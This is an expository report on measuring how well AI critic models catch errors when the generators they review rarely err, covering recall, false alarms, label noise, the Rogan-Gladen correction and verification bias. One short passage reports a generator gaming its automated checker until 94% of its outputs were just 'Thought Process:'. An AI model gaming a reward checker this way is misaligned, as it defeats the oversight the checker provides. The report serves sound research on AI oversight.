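# Evaluating AI critics when the models they review rarely make mistakes

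## What a critic is, how it is scored, and why rare errors are a problem

A critic is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it and reports errors in the answer. The answer usually comes from a second language model, the generator. Researchers also call a critic a verifier, reviewer or judge, although some verifiers return only a verdict of right or wrong, without an explanation. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced a critic named CriticGPT, gives an example of a full critique. ChatGPT had written a Python function that should open files only inside one permitted directory, and the code checked this by testing whether the file's path began with the directory's name. CriticGPT quoted that line and flagged it as insecure because a user could get past the check by giving another directory a similar name.

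### What critics are for

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help people judge answers. Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. This depends on people noticing mistakes, and OpenAI wrote that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become more subtle and harder for raters to spot. There was already some evidence that critics help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, and those who were shown a model's critiques found about 50% more. Their critic had to produce a criticism even when the summary was perfect, which becomes a much bigger problem when most answers have no flaws.

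Critics also supply a training signal without a person in between. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker scores each answer, and training reinforces high-scoring answers. The checker may compare the answer with a key, run a program against tests, or be another language model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors such checkers make, some of which lead the generator to learn bad habits. In one case, a language model used as the checker tended to approve anything that opened like a piece of reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the generator's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

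The third use is review before release, which has become routine in software. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it goes in. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a critic now reads every pull request at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Anthropic runs a team of reviewing agents on nearly all of its own pull requests. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that the agents' reported findings are usually right, but it doesn't measure how many bugs they miss.

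These uses require different trade-offs between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms. During training, Trębacz and colleagues want a checker that catches as many mistakes as possible, and they accept more false alarms in return. For the reviewer that programmers see, they deliberately let more mistakes through to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. So no single number is enough to judge how good a critic is.

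### Recall, false-alarm rate and precision

An imaginary generator has three successive generations, each a released or trained version. The base rate, which is the share of outputs with at least one mistake, is 20% for generation A, 4% for B and 0.5% for C. In 10,000 outputs from each, A has 2,000 faulty ones, B has 400 and C has 50. The rest are sound, meaning they contain no error serious enough to count. The same critic reviews all three generations. It reports the error in 80% of faulty outputs and raises a complaint about 5% of sound ones.

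The fall from A to B is about as large as one that OpenAI measured. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of responses with at least one major false claim as 22.0% for o3 and 4.8% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. A language model did the grading, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts its agreement with human checkers at 75%, so neither rate is exact. Errors have become rarer since. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT‑5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did.

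For generation B, the critic's work on 10,000 outputs comes out like this:

| | Critic reports an error | Critic reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Sound outputs | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Three rates follow from the table.

- **Recall** is the share of faulty outputs whose error the critic reports: 320 / 400 = 80%.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of sound outputs in which the critic reports an error: 480 / 9,600 = 5%.
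- **Precision** is the share of the critic's flags that point to a real error: 320 / 800 = 40%.

Recall and the false-alarm rate each use counts from only one row. Precision uses counts from both rows, so it depends on how many of the outputs were faulty.

For simplicity, the table gives each output at most one flag, although real critics often attach several comments to one answer, some right and some wrong. It also assumes that a flag on a faulty output names the actual error. If a critic flags something harmless in a faulty program and overlooks the bug, that is a miss, even though a verdict of "faulty" alone would have been correct.

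Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the critic judges correctly, is nearly useless when errors are rare. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a test of language models as checkers of written requirements, points out that a model that flags nothing would score 74% on its data. On generation C, a critic that flags nothing would score 99.5%, while the working critic, with its roughly 500 false alarms, would score only about 95%.

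### Papers that count the other way round

In the definitions above, a "positive" is a reported error, because errors are what a critic is meant to detect. *Two Truths and A Lie?* uses the same convention. Much of the literature on verifiers does the opposite and calls a correct answer the positive case, so a "false positive" there is a wrong answer that the checker accepted, which is a miss in this report's terms.

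Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, define their rates this way, and so does *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark in which critics check mathematical solutions step by step. The conversions are short:

| Source | "Positive" means | Recall is their | False-alarm rate is their |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two Truths and A Lie?* | an error | true positive rate | false positive rate |
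| Zhou and colleagues | a correct answer | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| *Hard2Verify* | a correct step | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| Gupta and Joshi | a correct answer | 1 − false positive rate | false negative rate |

Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. A false positive here is a wrong solution that the verifier accepted, so its recall as a critic is 66.4% and its false-alarm rate is 16.2%. A reader who took a false positive to mean a correct solution flagged as wrong would overestimate both, putting recall at 83.8% and the false-alarm rate at 33.6%.

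### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

An evaluator estimates a critic's true recall from the share of errors it catches in a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the observed figure, computed by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If a critic catches 80 of 100 faulty outputs, its observed recall is 80%, and the standard exact method, Clopper-Pearson, gives an interval from 71% to 87%. If it catches 8 of 10, the observed recall is the same, but the interval runs from 44% to 97%.

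If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This approximation is called the rule of three. It works because an event with true rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never happening in n trials, and that chance falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. The approximation is good once n exceeds about 30.

Suppose an evaluator checks 300 outputs of generation C and finds no errors. The rule puts the error rate below 1%, which is correct, but that bound is twice the actual rate of 0.5%. Such a result would not be unusual, since generation C has a 22% chance of producing 300 outputs without an error.

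The rule also works in reverse for a perfect score: a critic that catches all of n errors has a recall above roughly 1 − 3/n. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, ran into this with the automatic evaluators that check AI products for schools at the company MagicSchool. One of their evaluators caught 12 out of 12 deliberately written failures, and the lower bound on its capture rate was still only 73.5%. With 79 out of 79 the bound rose to 95.4%. (These bounds are a little stricter than the rule of three, because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in each tail where the rule leaves 5% in one.)

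All of this accounts only for chance variation in sampling. If the sample contains the wrong kind of error, the estimate will be off, but the interval will be just as narrow.

### CriticGPT, the study that set the pattern

The CriticGPT study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024), already involved many of the choices that evaluators now face. The researchers took programming questions and ChatGPT's answers from OpenAI's training pipeline, kept the answers that were mostly Python, and tested critics on two sets of faulty code. For the "Human Inserted Bugs" set, paid contractors edited bugs into the answers. The "Human Detected Bugs" set contained answers that an earlier rater had scored low and flagged for a clear problem.

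Both sets are biased. The detected bugs are natural errors, which the generator made by itself, but they tend to be easy to find because someone had already caught every one of them. The inserted bugs are planted errors. They were harder for people to find and more severe on average, and McAleese and colleagues concede that they differ substantially from the errors language models make unprompted.

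Contractors then compared four critiques of the same answer side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each on scales from 1 to 7. They rated

- whether the critique caught the particular bug on record,
- whether it was comprehensive, leaving out no clear and severe problem,
- whether it contained a nitpick, a complaint too small to be useful,
- whether it contained an invented error, which the paper calls a hallucinated bug,

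and how helpful it was overall. The first two ratings behave like recall and the next two bear on precision. Raters agreed with one another much more often about whether a critique had caught the bug on record than about nitpicks or comprehensiveness, which is a practical argument for having a known error in every test item.

On the detected bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. The reported interval, 60.5% to 65.1%, is a 69% interval. A 95% interval would be roughly 58% to 67%, which still excludes 50%.

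ChatGPT in 2024 produced plenty of bugs of its own, but McAleese and colleagues gave several reasons for inserting more. Raters reward style, struggle to check obscure claims, and overlook problems that the critique also missed. The last reason was that many answers contain no severe issue, which makes them less useful for improving a critic. They were writing about training data, but a test set made of such answers has the same weakness.

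Both of their test sets consisted entirely of faulty code, so the study shows how often critics add nitpicks and invented errors when reviewing a program with a bug. It cannot give a false-alarm rate on sound outputs. The later *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which plants errors in research papers, measures recall but does not directly assess precision. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) assessed both in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints and also gave each reviewer an untouched copy. The best system caught 70.6% of the errors planted in the astrophysics papers (±6.2 points at 95% confidence). Their "false-positive rate" is a share of the flags raised on clean copies, not a share of the sound papers, so it also needs converting.

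### Three difficulties when errors become rare

With a generator like A, an evaluator could skip most of this machinery, draw a few hundred ordinary outputs and see which errors the critic catches. The first problem with doing this for C is that it makes too few errors. Someone who checks 2,000 of C's outputs by hand should expect to find about ten faulty ones, the same sample size that produced the interval from 44% to 97%. One response is to look where errors are more common. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI tests factuality on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, and warns that error rates there should be much higher than in production. Such a set provides more errors to study but does not give the base rate.

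False flags also make up a larger share of all flags as errors become rarer. The critic in the example performs equally well on all three generations, yet its precision drops from 80% on A to about 7% on C because there are fewer errors to find. Before Rohlfs and colleagues recalibrated their evaluators, only 24 of 4,002 flags pointed to a real failure, a precision of 0.6%. They write that in a mature system, even a 1% false-positive rate is enough for false flags to outnumber real failures.

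The remaining difficulty is that the errors in the test stop resembling the ones the generator now makes. Planting errors provides enough test cases, but a critic may be excellent at finding planted errors and poor at finding its own generator's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) includes this possibility in its mathematical model of repeated checking. Natural errors from older generators are also an unreliable substitute, because stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues found this when they had 15 models check one another's answers, and *Hard2Verify* reports the same result for three leading models of 2025. For one verifier in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, recall fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger. The constant 80% recall in the running example is therefore probably too high for later generations. An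 evaluator who kept testing the critic on generation A's mistakes would still measure 80%, even if its recall on generation C's had fallen.

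## Deciding what counts as an error and measuring how often it occurs

Generation C's base rate of 0.5% depends on the generator, what the evaluator counts as an error, how serious an error has to be, and which tasks the generator works on. An evaluator has to settle the last three before labelling anything.

### Choosing the unit, the severity cut-off and the tasks

The 0.5% error rate is per output. If an output contains 20 factual claims, each equally likely to be wrong and independent of the others, the rate per claim is about 0.025%, or one claim in 4,000. If an agent builds a long piece of work out of 40 such outputs, about 18% of those pieces contain at least one mistake. Both figures come from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one error when each of n steps independently goes wrong with probability p. Real mistakes often cluster, as when one wrong step in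 a proof spoils the steps after it. A given rate per step then produces fewer faulty outputs than the formula predicts.

False alarms add up in the same way. A critic that wrongly flags 0.25% of sound claims will flag about 5% of outputs that contain 20 sound claims. It makes sense to use whatever people act on as the unit for counting, usually the whole answer for a chatbot and the code change for a pull request reviewer. Single steps are the better unit when training rewards each step of a proof separately.

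In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the automatic judge of a food-ordering agent with exhaustive human reading of the agent's conversations. The judge's pass-or-fail gate caught 2 of 9 recurring patterns of failure in one batch and none of 23 distinct defects in another. The paper does not merge these results into one recall figure because the units differ. The judge had also written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, yet all 220 passed because the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as a report from the critic as well as what counts as an error.

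A good working rule for judging an error's severity comes from *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on research mathematics. Expert referees graded 39 AI-written proofs as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the organisers told them to treat a gap as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it without anyone reviewing the repair.

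The cut-off for what counts as an error can reverse a verdict. One of these proofs followed a published paper almost line by line in places without citing it. It received "minor revisions" because the mathematics was essentially right, although the organisers thought a journal would probably have rejected it at once. Whether a critic that flags the missing citation is correct or raises a false alarm depends on the definition of an error. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports the same problem with tools that look for invented references. Which tool ranks first depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a "hallucinated" citation. *HALLMARK* therefore labels every entry with its type of error, so that anyone can re-score the tools under another definition. Evaluators of critics can likewise record the type and severity of each mistake and apply the cut-off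 afterwards.

The error rate depends just as much on the tasks, so a base rate for a critic's working conditions has to come from the tasks it will review. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists repair or remove the flawed questions in six physics benchmarks. On the corrected benchmarks, GPT‑5.6 Sol still got about 5% of answers wrong on one and 21% on another. The First Proof organisers used only problems that several leading models had failed in preliminary tests, so failure rates on those problems are weak evidence of how often models fail at everyday mathematics.

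### Why labelling mistakes take over

Suppose human raters read 10,000 outputs from generation C, of which 50 are faulty. The raters catch 90% of the faulty outputs and wrongly mark 1% of the sound ones as faulty, which would be careful work by most standards. They therefore mark 45 faulty outputs correctly and about 100 of the 9,950 sound ones incorrectly. More than two thirds of the outputs labeled as errors in the resulting test set are sound.

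The critic from the running example reports 80% of the 45 real ones, which is 36. If its false alarms are independent of the raters', it also flags 5% of the 100 wrongly marked outputs, or 5 more. It has now flagged 41 of 145, and its recall appears to be 28%. With the same raters and the same critic, the damage is much smaller for the older generations:

| Generation | Faulty outputs | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Apparent base rate | Critic's apparent recall |
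|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 18.8% | 77% |
| B | 400 | 360 | 96 | 4.6% | 64% |
| C | 50 | 45 | 100 | 1.4% | 28% |

Someone reading the last column would conclude that the critic had collapsed, when its true recall was 80% throughout.

The assumption of independence matters because raters and critics may misjudge the same outputs, such as a correct proof by an unusual route. If the critic flagged half of the wrongly marked outputs, its apparent recall would be 59%, and if it flagged all of them, 94%. Noisy labels can therefore make a critic look better or worse than it is, and the evaluator can't tell which from the labels alone.

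### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the raters' own error rates are known, an evaluator can work back to the true base rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and it is a standard tool for imperfect medical tests. Let b be the true base rate, s the share of faulty outputs that raters mark, and f the share of sound outputs that they wrongly mark. The share of all outputs they mark is then

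p = s·b + f·(1 − b),

and solving for b gives

b = (p − f) / (s − f).

For generation C, this is (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.5%, the true rate.

Researchers now apply the same correction when the rater is a model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate, as we do here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the share of correct answers, so its "sensitivity" is 1 − f (99% here) and its "specificity" is s (90%).

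The subtraction p − f is the weak point, because p and f are nearly equal when the generator is strong. Suppose the evaluator estimated f from 1,000 outputs known to be sound, and raters wrongly marked 10 of them as errors. The 95% interval for f then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The formula gives a base rate of 1.1% at the lower end of that interval and an impossible −0.4% at the upper end. Uncertainty about s matters much less, since any value from 80% to 100% keeps the estimate between 0.45% and 0.56%.

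Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines all the sources of uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + b²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of outputs rated, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known sound and known faulty outputs used to check the raters. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 1,000 and m₁ = 100, generation C's base rate comes out as 0.5% ± 0.7 percentage points. The middle term, which reflects uncertainty about f, supplies 87% of the variance. Checking the raters on 10,000 known sound outputs would narrow the margin to ± 0.3 points. Perfect labels on the original 10,000 outputs would give ± 0.14.

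Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to find which of the raters' error rates contributes more uncertainty, then doing more checking to measure that rate. For generation C, the formula gives a preferred ratio of about 66 sound outputs to every faulty one. Sound outputs are easy to find, but someone has to confirm that they are sound. An evaluator who took ordinary outputs from C and assumed they had no errors would measure f as 1.445%, the same as p, and the corrected base rate would be zero.

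*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about a different weakness, a small denominator, which occurs when the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad. The estimate for Generation C is still unreliable even though its raters' denominator, 0.89, is large enough to avoid this problem.

In published applications, the results of the correction depend heavily on the calibration data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the rates at which models recommended items missing from a catalogue. On the Amazon data, the correction did not change the ranking of the catalogues. On the MovieLens film data, where one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels, three of the four corrected rates were negative.

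*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled this more carefully. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of review comments as similar or not, and in a calibration set it wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) similar. The study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate was below 3.2%. Its confidence intervals came from 10,000 simulated repetitions that varied both the judge's error rates and the sample of papers. This is a sensible way to report the uncertainty, but a judge calibrated on 94 negatives could not measure a base rate of 0.5%. The correction also can't help when a judge flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out about their gate.

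The formula also assumes that s and f are the same in calibration and in use. The proportion of faulty items may differ between the two sets, but the raters must be equally accurate on both. If generation C's errors are subtler than the calibration errors and raters find only 45% of them, the corrected base rate comes out at 0.25%, half the true rate. Even when the assumptions hold, the formula corrects only the rate. It cannot identify which 45 of the 145 marked outputs are faulty, and testing recall requires that information.

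### When the benchmark is wrong

Labels based on a benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Ansari and colleagues examined 308 apparent errors across their six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the benchmark (such as a wrong reference answer or a missing assumption), 95 to the automatic grader, and only 19 to the model. In one case, GPT‑5.6 Sol gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6) and received no credit, although this equals the key's answer of √6P/18. A critic that correctly accepted the model's answer would be recorded as missing an error.

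The 6% share of real errors probably underestimates the share among all apparent errors. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists saw only questions on which every attempt by GPT‑5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. This selection favours faulty questions, because a wrong answer key causes every correct attempt to be marked wrong, whereas a model that slips occasionally will usually get at least one attempt right. The auditors also checked the question and key first, and if either was defective they recorded a benchmark error even if the model had also made a mistake. Still, these biases are unlikely to fully explain why so few apparent errors were real. On one benchmark, all 74 were faults in the benchmark or the grader.

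Other audits also found that the problem is common. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that bad labels or bad questions caused most of the models' apparent errors on most of the older, nearly mastered benchmarks it examined. The models still made some real mistakes on the cleaned versions. The research group Epoch AI reported on 11 May 2026, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its mathematics problems. By 12 June, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

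### What the CriticGPT study found about raters

There was already evidence in 2024 that labels could be unreliable. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

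The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. The 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem, while the 6% covers re-rated answers whether or not a critic would have flagged them. If the critic had reported a problem in one answer out of four, the problems contractors confirmed would have come to 6% of the whole set, no more than the second contractor found. The critiques may also have swayed the contractors who read them. The experiment does show that a critic can direct people to serious problems that a first rater missed. The 6% rate of disagreement is also informative, because it is twelve times generation C's base rate.

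Knowing about a bug also helped contractors agree on which of two critiques was better overall. They often disagreed about critiques of ordinary low-rated answers, but agreed significantly more when the answer contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this difference in agreement is why critics trained without inserted bugs were much worse. The inserted bugs were also more severe, which may have made agreement easier too.

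### Settling the labels

The easiest improvement is to have a second rater check every output the first raters marked. For generation C, that means rereading 145 outputs instead of 10,000. If the second rater has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, about 40 real errors and one wrong mark will remain, and the critic's apparent recall will rise from 28% to 78%. If half of the first raters' wrong marks remain, it will rise to only 39%.

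This is why the second rater must not know the first verdict. They should receive the marked outputs mixed with unmarked ones, without the critic's comments. The recommender study discussed above acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had five engineers judge each suspect task, forming their own view before using the automated analysis. Disagreements and low-confidence cases received further review. Generation C's two raters would disagree on about 100 outputs, and a third person should settle these because four or five of them contain real errors.

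Where possible, a dispute over whether an output is wrong should be settled with evidence anyone can check. A rater who thinks a program is wrong can supply an input that makes it fail. The First Proof referees did the equivalent for one rejected proof by constructing an explicit counterexample to a lemma it relied on. Existing tests are weaker evidence. OpenAI found that some SWE-Bench Pro tests rejected working programs for not matching details the task had never mentioned, and that others accepted incomplete solutions. A failed test is a reason to look at the output, but someone still has to confirm that the test checks for the right thing.

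Some cases will remain open. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some solutions from their first round nearly impossible to check. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems, and could not settle 689 of them. They published these as a separate "uncertain" set and noted why each question was in doubt and what kind of expert might resolve it.

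An "undecided" label does the same for a critic's test set, and the evaluator can then report a range. Suppose that raters confirm 40 errors in generation C's outputs and leave 10 cases undecided, and that the critic reported 32 of the confirmed errors and 4 of the undecided cases. The base rate is between 0.4% and 0.5%. Recall is 82% if, of the undecided cases, only the four it reported are real errors, and 70% if only the six it did not report are. Dropping the undecided cases would give 80%, but they probably include the subtlest errors, for which a critic is most needed.

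## Estimating recall from the generator's own errors

We consider natural errors before planted ones because they are the errors the critic will encounter in use. If the labels are correct, recall can be measured by counting how many of these errors the critic catches. The hard part is finding enough faulty outputs.

### How many faulty outputs the estimate needs

If a critic's true recall is R, the share it catches in a sample of n faulty outputs has a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/n). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. If L is the margin the evaluator will accept, then

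n = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / L².

For a recall of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 faulty outputs. Someone has to find these first, so the number of outputs to review is n divided by the base rate. Medical researchers plan studies of diagnostic tests the same way, with a formula that *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) credits to Buderer.

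| Generation | Base rate | Outputs to review for ±5 points | Outputs to review for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1,230 | 310 |
| B | 4% | 6,150 | 1,550 |
| C | 0.5% | 49,200 | 12,400 |

At ten minutes per output, 49,200 reviews would take 8,200 hours. The formula also requires a guess at the critic's recall, the quantity being estimated. If recall on generation C is 50%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 385 faulty outputs, and finding that many takes 77,000 reviews.

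This labeling requirement is specific to recall. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, compare recall with accuracy, where every reviewed item contributes to the estimate and the required sample size doesn't depend on the base rate. About 73 outputs are enough to measure an accuracy of 95% to within 5 points. For recall, only the faulty outputs contribute, so the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the base rate.

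Most evaluators will have fewer errors to work with. In 10,000 outputs from generation C, the critic should catch about 40 of 50 errors, and in 1,000 outputs about 4 of 5. The textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors. For 4 of 5, it runs from 45% to 115%. For 5 of 5, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the critic never misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known answers and found that these intervals are too narrow. With 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

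They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which consists of the true values that would make the observed share unsurprising. For an observed share p from n cases, with z = 1.96, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

This gives 67% to 89% for a critic that catches 40 of 50 errors, 38% to 96% for 4 of 5, and 57% to 100% for 5 of 5. The exact Clopper-Pearson method is also safe, though Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. All these methods assume that the errors are independent, but five bugs from one misread specification give an evaluator less information than five unrelated ones.

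### What happens when people check only the flags

People tend to check what a critic flags, as when users give feedback on a reviewer's comments. Such feedback can be used to estimate precision but not recall, because nobody checks the errors the critic missed. An evaluator who counts only the errors found this way will always measure a recall of 100%. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which arises whenever a positive test result makes people more likely to get the definitive examination.

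In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example of 500 patients who have a cancer scan. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But patients with normal scans are badly under-represented in that group.

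The standard correction, due to Begg and Greenes, applies the cancer rate among the checked patients in each group to the whole group. If 50 of 75 checked patients with abnormal scans have cancer, then about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans do. If 5 of 40 checked patients with normal scans have it, then about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans do. The corrected recall is 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%.

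For a critic whose flags have all been checked, the formula is

recall = T / (T + U × m/k),

where T is the number of true flags, U is the number of unflagged outputs, k is how many of those the evaluator checked, and m is how many of the checked ones contained an error.

In 10,000 outputs from generation C, the critic raises 538 flags, of which 40 are true. That leaves 9,462 unflagged outputs with 10 missed errors among them. Suppose the evaluator checks a random 1,000 of these. The possible results look like this:

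| Misses found in 1,000 | Estimated misses in 9,462 | Estimated recall | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 81% | 39% |
| 2 | 18.9 | 68% | 21% |
| 3 | 28.4 | 58% | 6% |

One time in three, then, the evaluator finds no errors and estimates perfect recall. By the rule of three, zero errors in 1,000 outputs is compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, the whole unflagged group would contain about 28 misses, and recall would be 58%.

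Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published medicine. One study of a self-administered test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. Resampling the data, a common way to get a confidence interval, doesn't help, because if the data contain no misses, none of the resamples will either.

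The correction also assumes that only the critic's verdict affects whether an output gets checked. Unflagged outputs that someone checked because a user complained contain errors more often than unflagged outputs in general, so treating them as a random sample would make recall look too low. The evaluator has to draw the unflagged sample at random.

Lawyers face the same estimation problem when they search millions of documents for the ones relevant to a case. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives the example of a search that retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a true recall of 25%. Recall estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 31%. Webber also notes that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to check fewer unretrieved documents, because this makes them less likely to find a relevant one they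 missed.

He recommends a Bayesian interval that starts as if the evaluator had already seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one in each group. In simulations of legal searches, this interval contained the true recall 95% of the time, compared with 86% for the normal approximation then in use. The same method works for critics, with flagged outputs in place of retrieved documents.

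### Why the misses set the price

*Auditing the Judge*, a paper on deciding which model answers people should review, gives an identity that shows how hard misses are to find. If b is the share of outputs that the critic flags, the error rate among the rest is

base rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − b).

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that recall and the remaining error rate are therefore not separate pieces of evidence. Once the base rate and b are known, each determines the other. With the critic's recall at 80% for all three generations, one unflagged output in 20 is faulty for generation A, one in 115 for B and one in 946 for C.

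To measure a recall of 80% within 5 points, an evaluator needs about 40 misses in the sample, even if the number of caught errors is known exactly. For generation C, that means checking some 37,000 unflagged outputs. Caught errors take far fewer checks to find, since about one flag in 13 is correct. Checking flagged outputs at a higher rate than unflagged ones therefore reduces the number of labels needed, but only slightly. The best split puts about 11% of the labels on flagged outputs and reduces the total from 49,200 to about 46,600. Webber found that a split of 20% retrieved to 80% unretrieved items worked reasonably well across a range of searches, though he warns that checking so few retrieved items makes precision hard to estimate.

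A large saving requires some other information about where the misses are, such as a second critic's score, the generator's own uncertainty, or disagreement between several answers to the same question. The critic's own confidence is the most convenient score, but it is least useful for finding errors that the critic confidently overlooks.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts the unflagged outputs into groups, or strata, by how suspicious they look. People then check a random sample from each group. To estimate the total number of misses, the evaluator multiplies each group's size by the share of its checked outputs that are faulty, then adds the results.

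Suppose a suspicion score places 8 of generation C's 10 misses among the 1,000 most suspicious unflagged outputs. The evaluator checks all 1,000 and finds those 8, then checks a random 1,000 of the remaining 8,462. The evaluator has a 78% chance of finding neither of the other two misses in this random sample, which gives an estimated recall of 40/48, or 83%. The chance of finding one is 21%. It would count as 8.5 misses and lower the estimate to 71%. If the evaluator had instead checked 2,000 unflagged outputs at random, they would have had a 9% chance of finding no misses and reporting 100% recall.

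Stratification usually brings the estimate closer to the truth, but it doesn't improve the guarantee. Even if the 1,000 outputs checked from the large group contain no errors, the critic could still have missed about 25 errors in that group, which would put recall at 55%. Ruling out a large number of errors in outputs that look fine still requires checking many of those outputs.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested the method on 1.7 million online comments with known labels. Their simulated moderation system was a keyword filter that caught 33% of toxic comments. A separate language model scored the comments that the filter let through, and these scores defined the strata. Compared with random sampling, the best designs reduced the number of labels needed by up to half, while the worst saved none.

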